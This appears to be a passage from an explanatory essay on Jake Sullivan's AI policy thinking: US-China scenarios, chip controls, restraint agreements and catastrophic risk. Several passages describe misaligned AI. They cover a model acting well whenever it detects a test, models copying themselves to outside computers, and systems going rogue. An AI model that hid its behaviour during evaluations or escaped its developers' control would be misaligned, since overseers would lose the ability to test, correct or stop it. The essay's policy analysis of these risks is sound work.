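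- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or level off for an extended period?
- Will rivals find breakthroughs easy to copy, or will catching up be slow and expensive?
- Is China racing to the frontier, or putting its resources into using AI and copying American advances later?

Superintelligence here includes "recursive self-improvement", the ability of an AI system to make itself ever more capable. On the podcast five months earlier, Sullivan had said he found that idea hard to grasp. The alternative to superintelligence is "bounded and jagged" AI, which may be superb at mathematics or coding but weak at judgment, and which stops improving for a while. The three questions have two answers each, which gives eight possible worlds.

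| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | America alone at the frontier |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Powerful AI spreads everywhere |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
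| Five | Bounded | Hard | Racing | A long contest in innovation |
| Six | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A contest to spread AI systems abroad |
| Eight | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | A market like those for earlier technologies |

Chip controls show how the method works. In World One, whoever reaches superintelligence first may keep the advantage, so Sullivan and Feldman would tighten the controls "to the limits of enforceability" across the whole semiconductor supply chain. The United States would need its allies' help to stop China from buying the same goods elsewhere.

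In World Three, China can copy breakthroughs quickly, and the value of the controls depends on how it does so. If it has built a good substitute for American chips, the controls are essentially useless. If it relies on theft or distillation (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one), it still needs chips to run what it copies, so the controls would delay China, though they would matter less than in World One.

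In World Seven, by contrast, AI has levelled off, copying is easy, and the main goal is to get other countries to adopt American systems. Controls help less there, and in extreme cases they could hurt America's effort to spread its technology. An official who defends strict controls and a chip seller who opposes them may therefore agree about how controls work and disagree only about which world they are in.

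The essay adds the complication that policy helps determine which world arrives, because tighter controls make catching up harder. Officials cannot simply ask whether chip controls suit a world in which copying is difficult, because the controls themselves could help make it difficult.

### A new Manhattan Project, or an agreement to slow down

World One is the most dangerous case for the United States. Sullivan and Feldman say Washington might have to consider a "Manhattan Project 2.0", with public money, military-style secrecy and close coordination between government and companies. The government might need new legal powers or wider use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Officials would have to choose between putting all development in one organization, which would be easier to secure, and keeping several laboratories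 in competition, which might be faster. The "more ambitious" relationship Sullivan had mentioned to Axios could take this form.

They also suggest something close to the opposite, a mutual restraint agreement in which America and China would limit development while both built safety systems that could keep pace. But they doubt it would last, because the two governments distrust each other, neither could easily verify what the other was doing, and either could gain by breaking the agreement and racing ahead.

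Those doubts are strongest in World One because a country that gets ahead there by cheating may stay ahead. In World Three the other country could copy the breakthrough, so cheating would probably bring a shorter advantage. Sullivan and Feldman think a deal might be more viable in that world, but their reason is that both countries would be more aware of the danger of superintelligence spreading to terrorists and rogue states. Restraint is easiest in World Two, where America has no close rival and could slow down on its own.

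Sullivan discussed verification in more detail in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S* (2026), a 9 February interview with Walter Isaacson for *Amanpour and Company*. He said America and China would "absolutely" hold AI talks as serious and technical as the nuclear talks of the Cold War. But inspectors, who can count missiles and warheads, have no comparable way to measure what an AI system can do.

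He offered one precedent, a 2024 agreement between Biden and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that people, not AI, would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "relatively low hanging fruit", yet it took almost a year to negotiate. The agreement shows that Beijing is willing to sign an agreement about AI. It also suggests that a deal to limit development, which would require both sides to give up far more, could take longer than World One allows.

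Others have since proposed fuller plans. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040*, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, proposes delaying superintelligence and having America and China be extremely open with each other about their research. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) covered a call for a "verified slowdown" that would stretch development over perhaps a decade instead of a year.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI urged the United States and China to pace AI development. Before the two presidents met, Forlini reported in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) that neither seemed interested. They did agree on an "incident line" for AI emergencies. García Herrero concluded in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (2026) that neither government intended to slow down. In October, Sullivan told a Harvard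 audience that he did not think China was ready to agree on "pacing the frontier", but that some diplomacy was unavoidable, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

### Planning without a forecast

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the one of the eight worlds they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. They also advise officials to prefer policies that work in several worlds or can be reversed. Under their proposal, the government would keep a plan ready for each world, the National Security Council would test American policy against the different futures, and the intelligence agencies would watch for signs that the odds were changing.

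But the paper never says which world is most likely. Isaacson suggested that World One might be. Sullivan did not say so himself, but replied that the heads of major American AI companies would say "this is the world we're living in". He also called easy catch-up "totally credible", citing Chinese companies' use of distillation. He wanted America to "lay chips on both bets" in the dispute over whether language models are enough or AI also needs models of the physical world.

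For some decisions this is good enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chip controls are worth nine units of security in World One and cost one unit of lost influence in World Seven. If those were the only two possibilities, the controls would pay off on average whenever World One had more than a one-in-ten chance, because 0.1 × 9 equals 0.9 × 1. Two officials who put the chance at 20 and 60 per cent could agree on the policy. The controls are also easier to reverse than sales, since Washington can license chips later but cannot recall those it has shipped. (Customers who have moved to Huawei may be hard to win back, so this advantage has limits.)

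A new Manhattan Project, by contrast, would be hugely expensive in the worlds that did not need it, so officials would have to think World One fairly likely before they began. It could also prompt China to start racing if it was not already doing so. The matrix cannot replace a forecast for this decision, and Sullivan does not give one. Waiting for clearer signs is risky too, because in World One the time to act may be short.

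In *The Tech High Ground*, published a few months later, Sullivan writes that the contest with China "will take decades, not years" and calls being first to a breakthrough a "short-lived prize". Those views fit a world where AI is bounded or easy to copy much better than World One, where being first could decide the contest. He seems to plan for a long contest and to treat superintelligence as the case to insure against.

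By late 2026 AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics and often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Sullivan was therefore right not to dismiss short timelines, and an early plateau now looks less likely. He still has some reason to hedge, because even "jagged" AI may excel at mathematics and coding, as he and Feldman wrote.

The value of America's lead, which Sullivan put at about six months in October, also depends on which of those worlds emerges. Six months is a modest commercial advantage if AI levels off, but it could be decisive if AI begins to improve itself and rivals cannot catch up.

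## How far does he accept arguments about catastrophic risk?

A lead in self-improving AI is useful to a country only if people there can control what they have built. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The usual explanation for how this might happen is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers did not intend. Misuse can occur without misalignment, since a terrorist group could get a model that follows instructions to help it make a biological weapon. Escalation is a danger between states, because a false alarm could start a war if armed forces rely on AI to detect an attack and respond within minutes.

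Someone can take one of these dangers seriously and dismiss the others. Governments dealt with terrorists and false alarms long before AI, so a national security adviser does not need much persuading about misuse or escalation. Loss of control is less familiar, and it was the last of these dangers that Sullivan took up in public.

### Talks with Beijing

The Biden administration addressed misuse mostly through domestic policy. Besides the model tests in the memorandum, it proposed that companies making synthetic DNA screen orders for dangerous sequences before filling them. Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he was glad the Trump administration had taken up the same proposal in its AI Action Plan.

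Reducing the risk of escalation required China's help. Sullivan met his counterpart Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, every few months for 12 to 15 hours of talks over two days. He described these meetings to the political scientist Ian Bremmer in December 2024 (White House, 2024). Sullivan said the Chinese had at first asked why they should cooperate with a country intent on competing with them, but by 2024 both sides accepted that they could compete and cooperate at the same time.

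Sullivan and Wang prepared a proposal for official talks on AI risk, and Biden and Xi agreed to it in November 2023. Diplomats and experts from the two countries met in Geneva in May 2024. In a late 2025 essay for Project Syndicate, reprinted as *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Sullivan wrote that the meeting "didn't produce any significant results", though the two sides did identify areas of risk that needed more work. He thought it mattered mainly because it was the first of its kind.

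In November 2024 Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan has said at different times that this took "months, maybe years", "more than a year" and "nearly a year" to negotiate. He says in the essay that it took so long because Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing to it would put some distance between China and Moscow.

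The statement is useful, but it covers only a small part of the escalation problem. It includes no way to verify compliance, and it applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons, not to the information behind that decision. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have controlled the decision. Neither government is known to have wanted to hand the decision to a machine, so both probably gave up little by making the promise.

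### "Too imponderable"

In the summer of 2025 Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that he sorted AI's risks and opportunities into four groups, which were security, economic, social and existential. Under security he put cyberattacks and biological weapons in the hands of terrorists, "wonder weapons" in the hands of a rival state, and the chance to strengthen America's defences. The economic risks were lost jobs and the concentration of wealth, while the opportunities were higher productivity and progress on problems such as climate change. Under society he listed misinformation and alienation, along with the possibility of access to teachers and doctors for everyone. The existential group ranged from a "robot apocalypse" to a superintelligence that brings "nirvana".

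Under this scheme an engineered pandemic is a security problem, and Sullivan wanted governments to work on it. He set aside the danger of losing control of AI, calling the existential questions "too imponderable at the moment", and said he was concentrating on the other three groups.

Labenz replied that he took existential concerns more seriously than that. "Just to be clear, I take them seriously," Sullivan answered. He felt less equipped to say what to do about them than how to respond to AI-assisted cyberattacks or improve social insurance for people whose work AI disrupts. He argued that solving those problems would "build muscles" that would later help with misalignment.

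Someone can consistently think a danger is serious without knowing what to do about it, but Sullivan's rule for policy is a problem in such cases. He said officials should identify each risk and ask whether government could reduce it. If it could, they should act, and if not, "then don't act". Under this rule, officials would make no effort against a danger that nobody knows how to reduce, however large, unless they counted the search for a remedy as action. The memorandum he had overseen was better in this respect, because it ordered tests for models that act maliciously on their own.

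Labenz objects that Sullivan's plan assumes there is time, an objection that is strongest for loss of control. Some of the work on nearer risks would also help against loss of control, though better social insurance would not. Good security against spies makes it harder for a model to copy itself to outside computers, and a government that can test models for hacking skill already has staff and equipment for other tests. But testers can measure hacking skill by setting a model a task, whereas a misaligned model might behave well whenever it detected a test, so a good result on a test for misalignment would prove less.

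But Labenz, who thought an intelligence explosion within two or three years was a real possibility, had no better plan for it. He said he could probably do little if one came that soon, so he too worked mainly on slower scenarios. Sullivan refused to give up, but he still put the nearer problems first. That is a reasonable way for one person to divide his time, but the argument is weaker for governments, which can pay some people to work on cyberattacks and others to work on misalignment.

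### From one sentence to an institution

By the end of 2025 Sullivan was treating misalignment as a subject for diplomacy. In the Project Syndicate essay he warns that terrorists might use AI to paralyse infrastructure, design biological weapons that evade detection or treatment, or send lethal drones almost anywhere without warning. He also says that armed forces could start a war by accident if they shorten the time for decisions, and that automated trading could crash a market. "Looking further ahead", he writes, one can imagine a powerful, misaligned system "threatening grievous harm to humanity". This is the most tentative item on the list, and he does not explain how it might happen. He still includes it among the dangers that the American and Chinese governments must discuss directly, because he argues that talks between academics and business leaders are no substitute.

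Many people take nuclear arms control as the model for such talks. Sullivan thinks the comparison has some merit but gives five reasons why it is imperfect:

- **Verification** is harder for algorithms than for warheads.
- **Peaceful and military uses** overlap more. Inspectors have long experience of telling a nuclear power programme from a weapons programme, whereas the same AI model can speed up medical research and help kill people.
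- **The threats** come from terrorists and from misaligned systems as well as from other states.
- **Private companies** lead the work, at least in America, so governments cannot settle everything between themselves.
- **The technology's future** is uncertain, whereas nuclear negotiators basically knew what a bomb could do.

These obstacles affect some agreements more than others. Verification matters most for a promise to slow down, and much less for sharing ways to test or control models. An American company that stops its model from escaping makes Americans safer whether or not Chinese companies do the same, and Americans are safer still if Chinese companies copy the method. Sullivan hints at this when he writes that misalignment presents different "opportunities for diplomacy" as well as different challenges, but he does not develop the point. Sharing also has limits, because a method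 that makes a model easier to control may make it more useful to an army.

He went further on PBS in February 2026, calling for a new international institution to work on safety and alignment. The risks he wanted it to manage included systems that might "go rogue" and work against humanity. Companies and civil society would have to belong to it along with governments. He did not want a copy of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, because AI has so many more uses than nuclear power. He left open what powers the institution would have, including whether it could stop a company from training a dangerous model.

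Sullivan is plainest in *The Tech High Ground*, published that spring, where he writes that competition without regard for risks "could lead to dangerous proliferation or loss of control". He wants America to lead in developing standard tests of what makes AI systems work and how they might fail, and to run them before release. For synthetic biology, he proposes common screening, limits on especially dangerous uses, and rules for reporting experiments that go wrong. As in 2024, he argues that people who think safety slows America down "have it backward".

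He also writes that this danger led the Biden administration to seek the nuclear statement. The two are only loosely related, because the statement guards against a government choosing to give an AI system authority over nuclear weapons, not against a system escaping its makers' control. The administration came closer to addressing loss of control with the memorandum's tests for autonomous malicious behaviour. Sullivan's essay is mostly about factories, supply chains and armed forces, and it mentions loss of control in only a few words. But he was writing for a foreign-policy audience, and he treated it as a normal reason for diplomacy.

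In one passage he writes that America needs a consensus on the ethical use of military AI, including on autonomous weapons and surveillance of its own citizens. He accepts that rivals are unlikely to observe the same limits and that this will make competition "more challenging". Elsewhere he tends to present safety and speed as supporting each other, so this passage is evidence that he would give up some advantage for a principle.

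### Does seeking a lead make catastrophe likelier?

Concerns about safety and competition sometimes lead to the same policy. Labenz suggested that a huge data centre in Saudi Arabia might be the kind of place where someone could start a self-improving AI system outside American control. Sullivan agreed "very strongly" that the most advanced training should not happen in the Gulf. He already wanted it in America for other reasons, so agreeing did not require him to change his position.

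The race objection concerns cases where the two conflict. If Washington tries to stay ahead, Beijing has a reason to speed up. Companies and officials in both countries then have less time to test each model, and anyone who stops to fix a fault risks losing the lead. If the race produces a system nobody can control, it harms both countries. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the race risked driving all of humanity "off a cliff".

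Sullivan's answer is managed competition, his policy of competing hard with China while using diplomacy to prevent conflict. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this policy could survive "even the advent of very powerful artificial intelligence". His precedent was the Cold War, when America and the Soviet Union built weapons while negotiating limits on them. He could also point to 2024, when Beijing agreed to the nuclear statement while the two governments were restricting each other's access to chips and minerals.

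The record supports his view that rivals can keep talking. It is weaker evidence that talking makes the race safer, since the Geneva talks produced nothing significant and the nuclear statement did not slow the development of any model. Managed competition was also designed mainly to prevent war. Two countries could avoid war and still rush an unsafe system into use, so preventing escalation would not show that they had prevented a loss of control over AI.

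Labenz asked whether a grand bargain could take the two countries off this path. Sullivan was sceptical, calling competition "a chronic condition" of the relationship that no single deal could end. His argument is persuasive about a settlement of the whole relationship, but it does not rule out a narrow agreement on the most dangerous AI research. Washington and Moscow limited some weapons while remaining rivals, and Sullivan himself outlined such a deal in the restraint agreement he and Feldman later discussed.

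Sullivan has been firmer that America should not seek to change China's government. Labenz described a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for democracies to use their lead to persuade China to stop competing with them, which sounded to Labenz like regime change. Sullivan said he respected Amodei but did not think American policy should have that aim. As national security adviser, he had also disagreed with Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, who argued for defeating the Chinese Communist Party. This matters to the race objection because a government that expects a rival's lead to result in its own overthrow has a strong reason to take risks to catch up.

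Even so, Beijing has to judge what a lead in AI would allow a later US president to do, and Sullivan's deliberate ambiguity about "strategic dominance" does not help it do so. He prefers to work out an approach gradually instead of borrowing a doctrine from nuclear deterrence. The ambiguity leaves room to negotiate, but it also lets Chinese planners assume the worst, and they may well do so because the chip controls are designed to keep China behind.

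*The Tech High Ground* replies more directly that greater technological strength gives America "more leverage to secure agreements on risk management". A lead could also help because the country in front can pause to fix a problem without falling behind. Both arguments depend on America being willing to give up some of its lead. Sullivan has not said in these essays and interviews how many months he would give up, or what test result would lead him to do so. A larger American lead could also make China less willing to sign an agreement, because a country that is behind may refuse a limit that would keep it in second place.

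### Pacing the frontier

At Harvard on 5 October 2026, Sullivan said that "perhaps the most important race of them all" was avoiding a race to the bottom, in which each country is so intent on beating the other that neither takes the necessary steps on safety. According to The Harvard Crimson, he estimated that China makes about 4 per cent as many chips as Nvidia, but that smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40 per cent. If he is right, better enforcement of the controls would give America more time, which it could use to work on safety.

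He also called Americans' distrust of AI "totally logical", because the people who build it have warned of mass job losses and human extinction. He was explaining the public's view, not giving his own estimate of the danger. His advice was to stop assuring people that the benefits would outweigh the harms and to offer them a plan for making AI safe and sharing the gains.

Sullivan doubted that China was ready to agree on "pacing the frontier," but reluctance in Washington was at least as visible. Eleven days before he expressed that doubt, Xi had urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Xi's words don't prove that he would accept a slowdown.

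The two presidents set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term they agreed to use for AI, alongside the incident line. The White House's summary did not define an incident, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance", which leaves little room for the institution Sullivan wants. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be close to the sustained, senior-level work on AI risk that Sullivan has urged since leaving office, and it would avoid the verification problem because neither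 side would have to slow down.

At the Harvard forum Sullivan also criticized Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who has argued that if there are to be killer robots, they should be American and not Chinese. Sullivan said he saw no difference between the two. The remark makes more sense if he meant machines that nobody commands, because it would not matter to their victims which country had built them. If he meant weapons under human command, it would conflict with his years of work to make sure that America has more powerful military technology than China.
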